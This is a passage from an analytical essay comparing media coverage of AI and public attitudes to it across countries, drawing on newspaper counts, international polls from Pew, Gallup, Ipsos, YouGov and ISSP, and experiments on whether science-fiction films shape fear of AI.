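|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4 | 31.1 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 14.4 | 21.9 |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2 | 35.0 | 21.4 | 15.4 |
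| South Africa | 206 | 44.7 | 32.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 |

The "safety, failures and limitations" category covers stories about machines that escape control, but also stories about systems that are unreliable or hard to understand, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. The figures in that column are therefore roughly an upper limit on stories about loss of control. Stories about some catastrophes, such as an attack with a weapon that AI helped to design, would count as deliberate misuse instead.

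On safety, the United States is about five points above India, a difference too large to be due to chance. But Australia is level with India, and South Africa is level with Britain. The South African figure comes from only 206 articles, so it could easily be five points too high or too low. Even so, the safety figures do not show that Western countries are consistently more fearful than the rest.

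The countries differ most in the column for jobs, inequality and the environment. South African papers mentioned these harms most often. Allaham and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the importance of social justice there, but they stress that they are not experts on the country. They also had access only to free articles, which excludes much of what paying subscribers see.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

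An average over almost three years can hide a short period in which talk of extinction was widespread. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, soon echoed the warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

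*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation by Horváthová (2025), examines how British newspapers presented AI as an existential risk and how this portrayal drew on science fiction. Such a close reading can reveal connections that a count would miss, but it cannot show how common they are.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) measures "AI anxiety" in the headlines of ten European and American newspapers. Its index is higher when headlines make AI seem alien, meaning autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. The index rose by only 10.59% after ChatGPT came out. The whole increase came from regional papers, and the index fell in national ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few prestigious newspapers spread the fear, though regional papers may have been reprinting alarming stories from news agencies.

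The figures from Allaham and colleagues include the months around both warnings, so the 6.7% isn't a result of looking too early. Readers probably saw much more about extinction than that in June 2023 and much less in 2022. Experiments on readers would be needed to find out whether a few weeks of intense coverage can change people's fears for longer.

All of these counts stop in 2024, and the subject has since become harder to avoid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction in September 2026 when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10% and that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people took the post for a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios replied that prominent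 figures had been giving similar estimates for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance at 10–20%.

On the same day, Axios ran an explainer for newcomers, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which defines "p(doom)" as insiders' shorthand for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people who use the term mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Anyone who counts articles about AI catastrophe has to decide which of these outcomes to include, and a broad definition could produce a much larger share than a narrow one.

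Existential risk may take up more of the news in 2026 than it did in 2024, but it started from a low level. Even if its share of reported harms in North America had tripled to about 20%, it would still be far below the share that societal risks had before.

### Papers in other languages

Few comparisons of AI coverage include newspapers in languages other than English. In one that does, researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen studied the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the reporting was more critical than people who accuse journalists of AI hype tend to assume. All three papers made the kind of comparison that Andrew Ng complains about, likening AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

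Three respected newspapers can't represent their countries, and editors at *Folha* probably read the *New York Times*. If they copied the comparison from it, English-language news may have an influence far beyond its own readers. That would help explain why people abroad know these warnings, but it would also reduce the difference in exposure between countries, which the story explanation depends on.

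In *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) also studied the world's press, focusing on the dates when coverage peaked in ChatGPT's first full year. They identified two kinds of political fear, one of which was fear of the machine. Because they chose the busiest dates and looked for narratives rather than counting them, their study is good evidence that this fear exists in international coverage, but not that it dominates.

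*A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, the broadest count, covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the chatbot's release. The main themes were education, professional work, governance and social inclusion, and the general trend in tone was towards cautious optimism. Automatic measures of tone are less reliable across so many languages, because a word list or program that works well in English may miss a good deal in Swahili or Arabic.

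Research on public attitudes to AI has a similar geographical bias. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that 28.3% were about the United States, 8.4% about China and 5.6% about India. Only 3.2%, or about eight, analysed news media. Comparable counts from Japanese-language and Arabic-language newspapers would be especially useful, because people often cite Japan as the place with different stories and the Middle Eastern figures above come only from English-language newspapers.

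### Several visions in each country

To call Chinese news hopeful and American news fearful is to treat each country as if it had one imaginary, a single shared vision of its future with AI. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2026), in *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, tested that assumption with 40 interviews, 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. They spoke to experts from industry and universities in all three countries, and from the media and nonprofit organisations in Germany and the United States. They found three dominant visions in each place:

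| Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A race for sovereignty, which Germany can win through well-regulated innovation | A race for global dominance | AI as a trustworthy solution to problems such as inequality and crime |
| AI as a tool under human control | AI as the key technology of the future, with Silicon Valley at the centre of its regulation | China as a "stumbling" superpower, proud but short of chips and breakthroughs |
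| Cooperation across borders and industries | AI as a tool that does harm or good depending on people | A technology culture that prefers quick returns to long-term research |

None of the nine narratives is a story of AI rising up against humans. The Germans and Americans who described AI as a tool did so partly to calm a debate they thought had too many utopias and dystopias, and one German interviewee blamed references to the Terminator films. Experts in both countries therefore agree that the frightening story is circulating, but they do not tell it themselves.

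The Chinese interviews show that not everyone in China is confident about the country's AI. Some interviewees thought that state support favoured large companies over the small teams that make real discoveries. They admired ChatGPT as the kind of innovation China had failed to produce, and often idealised European data protection law. But they worried about whether China would succeed with AI, and hardly at all about what AI might do if the country succeeded. Ten experts are far too few to represent China, and experts everywhere may differ from the public.

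Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach had earlier found a similar mixture in official documents. *Talking AI into Being* compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and used international competition as a reason to act quickly, but they promised to build different societies with it.

Newspapers within one country can differ as much as newspapers in different countries. When Allaham and colleagues sorted American outlets by political leaning, harms to jobs, society and the environment appeared in 40.2% of the harm-reporting articles from centre-right outlets but only 25.7% of those from outlets further right, which is below the Indian figure. Outlets on the right focused more on misuse and discrimination, including complaints that the government was trying to make AI "woke".

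Right-wing outlets also seem to have been more willing to discuss human extinction. When covering AI safety, they tended to write about AI annihilating humanity or taking control of civilisation, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. The evidence for this is a set of examples rather than a count. Even so, it is hard to square with the view of David Sacks, a Republican official who blames fear of AI on a campaign by effective altruists, because it suggests that conservative editors were drawn to the subject too.

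### Why the coverage differs

Culture is only one possible reason why Chinese newspapers cover AI more hopefully than American ones. The state owns most Chinese media and has made AI a national priority, so editors have little to gain from articles that cast doubt on it. State control also limited what Richter and colleagues could learn from Chinese journalists, who were willing to advise them but declined to give interviews because sharing views with foreign researchers is sensitive. Hopeful coverage written under these conditions may reflect official policy more than what Chinese journalists or readers believe.

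Indian articles about AI were about as rarely negative as Chinese ones in Piper and Pearman's sample, but press control cannot explain the Indian result. Most Indian newspapers are private businesses that compete for readers. Governments can put pressure on them, for instance by withholding advertising, but do not run them. India's large software industry and a prime minister who promotes AI may partly explain why so few articles were negative. Another reason may be that English-language papers in India write for the people most likely to profit from the technology.

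Journalists' dependence on companies for information is another possible explanation. According to *An Alien in the Newsroom*, coverage of AI relies heavily on company sources. This can make the news more positive or more negative, depending on the company. Companies announce products and not failures, which would normally make coverage more positive. But in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies flood the public with talk of possible future risks, whereas tobacco companies defended themselves by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. A reporter who relied on Jensen Huang would write that such talk is nonsense, while one who relied on Anthropic would write that the danger is real.

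Many of the AI companies and campaign groups are in the United States, so their warnings are local news there. American newspapers can cover an alarming post by an Anthropic employee as a story about a major San Francisco employer and a share sale that interests American investors. A newspaper in Lagos or Jakarta has less reason to cover it. Donors' money may also increase American coverage, and Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticizes journalists for rarely mentioning the biggest donors.

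These explanations are plausible for the bursts of coverage in 2023 and 2026. But between 2022 and 2024, existential risk took up a larger share of the news in Europe and the Middle East than in North America, the opposite of what we would expect if proximity to the companies and their critics were the main cause.

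## Which publics are most worried about AI

North American newspapers cover AI more negatively than papers in China, India and the Middle East, but that would matter little if North Americans were no more worried than anyone else. Several pollsters surveyed large international samples about AI in 2025 and 2026. Their questions differed, and a country's public can appear worried in one survey and relaxed in another.

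### Global surveys by Pew, Gallup and Ipsos

Concerns about AI are "especially widespread in high-income countries", according to a chapter title in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which presents a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries published in September 2026. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. A median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% felt both equally, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The median is the middle country's figure, so every country has equal weight regardless of population. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

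On this question, then, the contrast is between publics that are more concerned and publics that are less concerned. Hardly any are enthusiastic.

In early 2025, Pew had asked the same question in 25 countries and found medians of 34% mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Concern and excitement about AI*, 2025). The rise from 34% to 37% may be due to the later survey covering more countries, though Pew did find that concern had grown in some places. In 2025, concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Of these, only the United States and Australia are in the Anglosphere, and Brazil counts as Western only under a broad definition.

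In 2026 Pew also asked people how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. South Koreans and Australians were the most pessimistic, with 76% expecting fewer jobs, followed by Americans with 71%. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, and only 9% expected more. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more. According to TechSpot, people in richer countries were also more likely to think AI would widen the gap between rich and poor.

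Gallup published a survey of 37 countries five days after Pew's, and it gave a much more positive impression. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, and in 18 most thought it would be good for their country.

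The two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but fears for the job market could truthfully tell Gallup that AI makes them feel good and tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited about its spread. Pew also describes AI use as increasing, which invites people to think about its future.

Negative feelings about AI outnumbered positive ones in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Gault reports that the Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell suspects people who are already under stress may react worse to AI, though the data cannot separate that stress from feelings about AI. His explanation seems plausible for Palestinians in 2026, and perhaps for Americans. Egypt does not fit easily with the theory that Western stories make people fear AI, although Egyptian television does borrow from *The Terminator*.

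Diego-Rosell also said that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta rank near the top for worry, and that such worry "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". He did not yet have results for Germany or France. English is a main or official language in five of the six countries he named, and the Dutch speak it unusually well. His list therefore supports a claim about English speakers at least as well as one about the West. Gallup plans to extend the study to 140 countries, which should help to decide between the two claims.

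In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) still describes optimism as outweighing concern across the 37 countries. A public can apparently rank high for worry yet be more hopeful than worried.

The annual AI Monitor from Ipsos, a French polling company, asks people separately whether products and services using AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous, so respondents can report both feelings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the two feelings as nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people. In Ipsos (2026), 54% of respondents said that AI products had already profoundly changed their daily lives, and 66% expected them to do so in the next three to five years.

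David Sacks compared China, at 83%, with the United States, at 39%, using figures from an earlier Ipsos survey about the benefits and drawbacks of AI. In the same survey, Canadians were about as positive as Americans, and the Dutch were less positive, at 36%. Sacks blamed pessimism about AI on a small circle of American donors, an explanation that is harder to apply to the Netherlands.

### Is it the West, the rich or the English speakers?

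Attitudes to AI differ within "the West", if that means Europe and the countries that Europeans settled. YouGov, a British polling company, surveyed nine of these countries in August 2025. Only 25–28% of people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. People in France, Germany and Italy were also less negative than those in the four English-speaking countries.

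| YouGov, August 2025 | Four English-speaking countries | Five Western European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawbacks will outweigh benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Workers worried about AI's effect on their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same worry among people aged 18–29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

The two groups do not overlap in any row, which is rare in international polling. Spain and the English-speaking countries differ by at least 21 points, about half the gap between China and the United States in Sacks's figures, although the questions were not identical. Anyone who treats the West as one audience has to explain why so much of the variation is within it.

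YouGov also asked about AI's effect so far in 17 areas of life, and the English-speaking countries were generally more negative. Countries differed most on job security, where the net score (the percentage who saw a positive effect minus the percentage who saw a negative one) was −56 in Britain and +10 in Spain. Britain was again the most negative on creative culture, at −25, compared with +30 in Spain. But every country was positive about AI's effect on everyday convenience and on healthcare, where net scores ranged from +21 to +50.

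The division between English speakers and the rest disappears when workers are asked about their current job. Only 16–27% in each country were worried, and the English-speaking countries were scattered through the ranking. This may be because people know their own job from experience but rely on what they hear about less familiar things, which would fit the idea that stories make people fear AI. But the low figures also leave less room for countries to differ, so I would not draw a strong conclusion from this without an experiment.

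Other polls support the view that English-speaking publics are among the most worried about AI. In Ipsos's 2025 survey of 23,000 adults in 30 countries, people in Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada were more nervous about AI than people in the largest EU economies, who were also more excited about it (Booth, 2025). Booth adds that this split seemed to be related to how much people trusted governments to regulate AI. In a Public First poll covered by GZERO Media (2026), Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI of the 15 publics surveyed.

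Wealth explains some of the answers better than language does. South Koreans do not speak English at home, but are as pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs as Australians are. This would make sense if people in rich countries expect AI to take mainly office work, because rich countries have more office jobs. But wealth does not explain general feelings about AI well. Israel is rich, yet Israelis are unusually excited about AI, and Danes are much more positive than Britons even though Denmark is richer than Britain.

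The claim that Western publics are more fearful of AI is too broad to be useful. Surveys by several companies, which asked different questions, better support the narrower claim that people in the rich English-speaking countries view AI more negatively than people in Western Europe. But that claim covers only nine or ten countries, and several others fit it poorly.

### Countries that fit no simple line

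Italy is the clearest example of the two surveys giving different results. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, as were about half of Americans. In YouGov's survey a few months later, Italians were slightly positive about AI's effect on job security (+6) and clearly positive about its effect on creative culture (+17), while Americans were among the most negative publics overall. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. Italians were probably uneasy about the growing use of AI in general but had few complaints about what it had done so far. Pew also interviewed Italians by telephone, while YouGov used an online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology.

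Greece was close to Italy in Pew's survey and again looks worried in the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes around the world ask people in their own countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses ISSP answers from 29 countries. In the average country, about 60% of people were very or somewhat worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next 10 years. The figure was 68% in the United States and roughly 43% in Finland, and Greece was near the top. Neither Greece nor Italy is part of the Anglosphere, and I know of no evidence that killer robots are common in Greek films.

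The Philippines had the highest figure, at about 82%. Filipinos were also the most uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car and with having a robot operate on them. The story explanation might fit the Philippines, where English is an official language and American films are popular. Nigeria is harder to explain this way, because English is also an official language there, yet Nigerians were the most optimistic in the Public First poll.

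Pew's results make the Philippines look even more unusual. According to TechSpot, more people there and in Thailand said they were not sure what AI would do to jobs. Pew asked people what they expected to happen, whereas the ISSP asked how they felt, and a person can easily be worried about losing work while unsure whether it will happen.

South Koreans show the reverse pattern. In 2025 only 16% were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in any of Pew's 25 countries, but in 2026 they were more likely than almost any other public to expect job losses. Many seem to accept that AI will destroy jobs without letting this outweigh the benefits they hope for. Officials there describe AI as a race the country must not lose, so people may see the job losses as necessary to keep up. Whether South Korea ranks among the most fearful countries or the calmest therefore depends on whether a poll asks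 about jobs or about concern and excitement.

Brazil's position also varies by source. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, yet GZERO Media lists Brazil with Nigeria, Vietnam and India as the countries with the most favourable balance of opinion on AI's effect on society.

Some surveys reverse the usual pattern. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* covers a poll in which fear of job losses was highest in the Philippines, India and Indonesia and lowest in Estonia and the Nordic countries. The share of people who were concerned minus the share who were not was +61 in the Philippines and +40 in India, but −44 in Sweden and −42 in Denmark. Low-income economies averaged +7 and high-income ones −20, the opposite of what Pew's forecasts about jobs would suggest. The results suggest that people with little money to fall back on find the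 threat more frightening, even if fewer of them are sure it will happen.

Young people's worry about AI does not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries either. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) compares members of Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s onwards, in 33 countries. The share who called the dangers of AI "very serious" was 40% in India and the United States, 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, 34% in Kenya and Australia, 31% in Poland, and 30% in Britain, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Young Chinese people were far less worried than young Americans, so the comparison Sacks often makes holds here. But China is not representative of non-Western countries, and a survey that compared the United States with India instead would have found no gap.

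India also scored high in a study that asked about specific jobs. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each country about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. India and Saudi Arabia are outside the West by any definition.

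Dong and colleagues also tried to explain the differences by asking people how much each job requires traits such as warmth, fairness and imagination, and how far an AI could have them. Someone who thinks a judge must be fair, and that an AI cannot be, has a large mismatch for that job. People with larger mismatches were more afraid of AI in that job, and the mismatches also helped to predict which countries feared it most. A society can therefore have little fear of AI journalists but a strong fear of AI priests. Stories might affect these judgements by teaching people that machines are cold, but religion or experience of bad human judges might also affect them.

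### What it means that countries explain 5–7%

All these comparisons use national averages, which hide how much people within each country disagree. Bautista and colleagues measured this disagreement for the three ISSP questions, about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries account for only about 5–7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest is among people in the same country.

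The calculation starts from a model in which the only information about each person is their country. The model splits the variation in answers into differences between country averages and differences among people within each country. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between countries. It would be 0% if every country had the same average, and 100% if everyone within a country gave the same answer but countries differed.

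Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is worried about jobs, even when two countries are far apart by the standards of the survey. In the United States, 68% of people are worried, compared with 43% in Finland. If we pick one person at random from each country, only the American will be worried in about 39% of pairs (0.68 × 0.57), and only the Finn in about 14% (0.43 × 0.32). In the other 47%, they will give the same answer.

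It would be a mistake to conclude that countries hardly differ. For yes-or-no answers, statisticians usually compute the intraclass correlation as

country variance ÷ (country variance + 3.29),

where the variance is measured on the log-odds scale and 3.29 is a fixed value for the variation among individuals. An intraclass correlation of 6% then implies a country variance of about 0.21, or a standard deviation of 0.46. If the average country has 60% of its people worried, a country one standard deviation below it has about 49% and a country one above has about 70%. A figure that sounds negligible is therefore compatible with a gap of more than 20 points between fairly ordinary countries. Individuals vary so much that even large national gaps make up a small share of the total.

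This result does not refute the claim that stories help explain the gap between countries, and that gap is real. But every country in the survey has large numbers of both worried and unworried people, so it seems careless to talk of "Western fear" and "Asian optimism". If national culture shaped attitudes as strongly as popular accounts suggest, people who share a culture should agree more than they do. Stories could still explain some of the variation within a country, because neighbours watch different films and read different news. To find out, researchers would have to measure what each person watches and reads.

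### Why the same answer can mean different things

Some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever the subject, and this habit is more common in some countries than in others. It matters most for the Ipsos questions, which ask people whether they agree that AI makes them excited and whether they agree that it makes them nervous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people in one country say they are excited and 60% say they are nervous, while in another country the figures are 45% and 50%. More people are nervous in the first country, but excitement exceeds nervousness there by 10 points, while in the second country nervousness exceeds excitement by 5 points. The same people often report both feelings to Ipsos, which may reflect honest ambivalence, a habit of agreeing, or some of each.

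Survey researchers have often found that Japanese and Korean respondents prefer the middle of a scale, which could make both publics look calmer than they are. Pew's question offers "equally concerned and excited" as a middle answer, and most South Koreans chose it in 2025. In the ISSP, people rated their comfort with driverless cars and robotic surgery from 0 to 10, and Bautista and colleagues counted scores of 0–3 as uncomfortable. Someone who avoids extreme answers would rarely give a score that low. This habit may partly explain why Japan and South Korea appear more comfortable than other countries with both technologies, but it cannot explain why 76% of South Koreans expect fewer jobs.

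Translation adds further uncertainty. In English, "concerned" is milder than "worried", but Italians would usually say *preoccupato* for both. When Gallup tested its questions, even "more hopeful or more worried" did not produce simple answers, because people had mixed feelings they wanted to explain.

Survey methods can also affect how worried a public appears. In Pew's 2025 survey, interviewers telephoned people in most of the richer countries and visited them at home in most of the poorer ones. Americans and Australians, who were both in the most concerned group, answered online. People tend to be more negative when they answer without an interviewer, so the method may explain part of the difference between Americans and Britons.

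Ipsos relies mainly on online panels. In Britain or Sweden, nearly everyone is online, so a panel can come close to representing the population. In India, Indonesia or South Africa, it leaves out many poorer and rural people, and Ipsos cautions that its samples in such countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the public as a whole. The surveys therefore compare typical Britons with fairly prosperous Indians, who have more reason than most to expect that AI will help them. Indians as a whole may be less optimistic than the Indians surveyed.

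*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) finds that political regime partly explains why people in emerging economies are more accepting of AI. Some of that acceptance could reflect reluctance to criticise a government priority.

Low familiarity with AI can make a country look more optimistic than it is, because Gallup's figures for expected benefits cover only people who had heard of AI. Gault reports that a median of 81% of people in Gallup's countries knew that AI tools exist. Suppose that 95% of adults in a rich country have heard of AI and 45% of those expect it to help, while in a poorer country only 50% have heard of it but 70% of those expect it to help. The poorer country looks far more optimistic, but the hopeful make up only 35% of all its adults, compared with 43% in the rich country.

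Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of adults in the United States, France, Germany and Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. These differences are large enough to affect comparisons of worry between countries, because people who have barely heard of AI have had little chance to worry about it.

When Pew asked about AI's effect on jobs in 2026, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs and 25% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, the median share expecting fewer jobs rises to about 61%. TechSpot notes that in many middle-income countries, richer and better educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. Part of the gap between rich and poor countries may therefore close as more people hear about AI, possibly because people in poorer countries become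 more pessimistic.

More knowledge does not always bring more worry, though. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, concludes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it in general but can be more concerned about particular risks. Gallup likewise found that frequent users trusted AI more and worried less. Diego-Rosell does not know whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people are more likely to use it. The relationship does not hold across countries, since Americans have heard a great deal about AI and use it a lot but remain unusually negative.

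The difference between the Anglosphere and Western Europe is least affected by these problems. YouGov asked the same questions in the same month in nine rich countries, where almost everyone is online and nearly everyone has heard of AI. People in Britain and Spain may still have different habits when answering surveys, but those habits would have to differ a great deal to produce a gap of more than 20 points. Comparisons between the United States and India or Kenya are much weaker, because lower reported worry in India or Kenya could reflect real calm, unfamiliarity with AI, or a sample that leaves out poorer people.

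## Whether films and news reports change what people fear

Surveys can show that Britons view AI more negatively than Spaniards, but not whether films or newspapers contributed to the difference. Experiments in which researchers randomly choose who sees a frightening story provide better evidence. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so if the group that saw the story ends up more afraid, the story is the likely cause.

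### How a story could make people afraid

Cultivation, the slowest of the proposed mechanisms, is the theory that long exposure to media gradually shifts people's beliefs towards the world the media show. George Gerbner and other American researchers developed it in the 1970s from studies of television, which showed far more violence than most viewers would ever encounter. They argued that heavy viewers came to see the real world as more dangerous. If films about AI work in the same way, someone who has watched films about killer computers for 30 years should be more afraid than someone who has seen few of them, and one more film should make hardly any difference. But English-language films seem to be mixed in how they portray AI, and perhaps slightly negative, so a lifetime of watching them should produce only mild unease.

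Stories could also raise fear by being easy to remember. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Few people have seen a machine attack anyone, but many can picture the Terminator. If films raise fear this way, a brief reminder of a killer robot should be enough to raise it, and the fear should fade along with the image. True stories should raise fear at least as much as invented ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses the heuristic to explain why people reacted so strongly to news about Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide was linked to his use of a chatbot.

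A third possibility is that people get lost in a story. Psychologists call this "transportation", because the reader or viewer seems to travel to another world. According to *Empowering Stories*, a psychology paper, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock attributed the persuasive power of stories to this state, which changes people's thoughts and emotions and fills their minds with images. A film should therefore affect a gripped viewer more than a bored one, and should have more effect than a headline. A moving film about a kind robot should also make people like robots more.

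Finally, fiction may give people a shared vocabulary for AI without making them more afraid of it. Saying "like Skynet" is quicker than explaining how a military computer might escape human control. If this is the only effect films have, people should often mention them when talking about AI, including films they have not seen. But those who have watched the most should be no more afraid than anyone else.

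### Reminding people of killer robots

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether killer-robot fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They describe the experiment on the political-science site Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so they had just been thinking about science fiction, and the other half answered afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether the phrase "killer robots", which campaigners for a ban use, turns people against the weapons.

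Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the most devoted fans. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

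The order of the questions was random, but people chose for themselves what to watch, so the result for fans does not show whether films change attitudes. Fans may have learned to distrust armed machines from films, or people who already distrusted them may enjoy films that match their views. The extra opposition after a reminder is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to get the reminder. But it appeared only in a small part of the sample, and such results are more likely to be flukes.

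For everyone else, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a quick reminder of a killer robot is enough to cause fear. It provides much less evidence about cultivation, because if decades of films had already made Americans wary of armed machines, both halves of the sample would have shared that wariness, and comparing them could not have revealed it.

Pictures of film villains had no more effect than questions about films. Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed a national sample of Americans pictures of menacing AIs from films, real virtual assistants or real personal robots, or no picture. The pictures did not change people's opinions on developing, funding or banning AI, but a single sentence did. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", 59% among those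 who read that it can solve many of the world's problems, and 58% among those who read neither. Reading one frightening sentence lowered support by about three points, a small effect from very little text.

### Watching a whole film

Showing people a picture or asking them a question is a poor substitute for showing them a whole film. Few experiments use whole films, because they take so long, and the best example is small and about a decade old. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students in Germany to watch one of two films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing thief and his care robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science-fiction film without robots. The two groups found their films equally absorbing. They answered questions about care robots straight after the film and again about 16 days later.

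| Difference between the two groups, on five-point scales | Straight after the film | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Has a clear idea of what care robots are | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Is willing to use one | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The film gave students a much clearer idea of care robots, and the effect had hardly faded two weeks later. Their willingness to use one barely changed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the true effect on willingness straight after the film could range from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

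Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that such machines fitted their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the film was randomly assigned, so people who already liked robots may have paid more attention to what the robot could do. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a machine could put some people off it, which might explain why overall willingness did not rise.

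Students who felt more absorbed in the film did not respond differently from the others, so the experiment does not support the idea that absorption makes stories persuasive. The results fit better with the idea that films give people something definite to picture and talk about.

*Robot & Frank* has a likeable robot, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might make people more negative. A similar experiment that used *The Terminator* and measured fear some weeks later would be a much better test of whether dark films make people afraid. In the only earlier experiment on science fiction and robots that Appel and colleagues knew of, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Fiction can apparently make a strange machine less frightening, at least when the story is friendly.

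### Stories about AI weapons in four countries

The survey by Bode and colleagues is one of the few studies to ask people in several countries both which stories they know and what they think of AI, though it is not an experiment. YouGov questioned about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. Respondents read descriptions of four kinds of story, in which AI provides more capable weapons, overthrows its creators, raises doubts about what it means to be human, or acts as a companion and guardian. They said which stories they knew and which had influenced them most, then wrote about AI weapons in their own words.

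Familiarity with the stories did not consistently go with negative views of AI weapons. Indians and Americans knew the stories best, and the Americans were mostly negative, but the Indians were the most positive of the four groups. Many Indians wrote that AI was good for the army or could save lives. They knew darker films too. More than a quarter of them named particular films or other works, especially *Enthiran* (which has an army of murderous androids), its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*. Bode and colleagues point out that the Indian answers match an earlier Ipsos poll from 2020, in which India was the only country where a majority, 56%, supported autonomous weapons.

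The Japanese results pose the opposite problem for the story explanation. Japanese respondents said the uprising narrative had little influence on them, and 34% said that none of the four stories had influenced them, compared with 9% of Indians. Yet most of their written comments on AI weapons were critical. Some opposed war of any kind, and one referred to the country's "Peace Constitution". Japan's memory of the Second World War is a more obvious source of these views than films about robots.

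| Country | People | Has popular culture influenced your view on regulating AI weapons? | Answered "I don't know" when asked to explain | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 508 | 39% yes | 58% | Mostly negative |
| India | 510 | 57% yes | 50% | Mixed, with the most positive ones |
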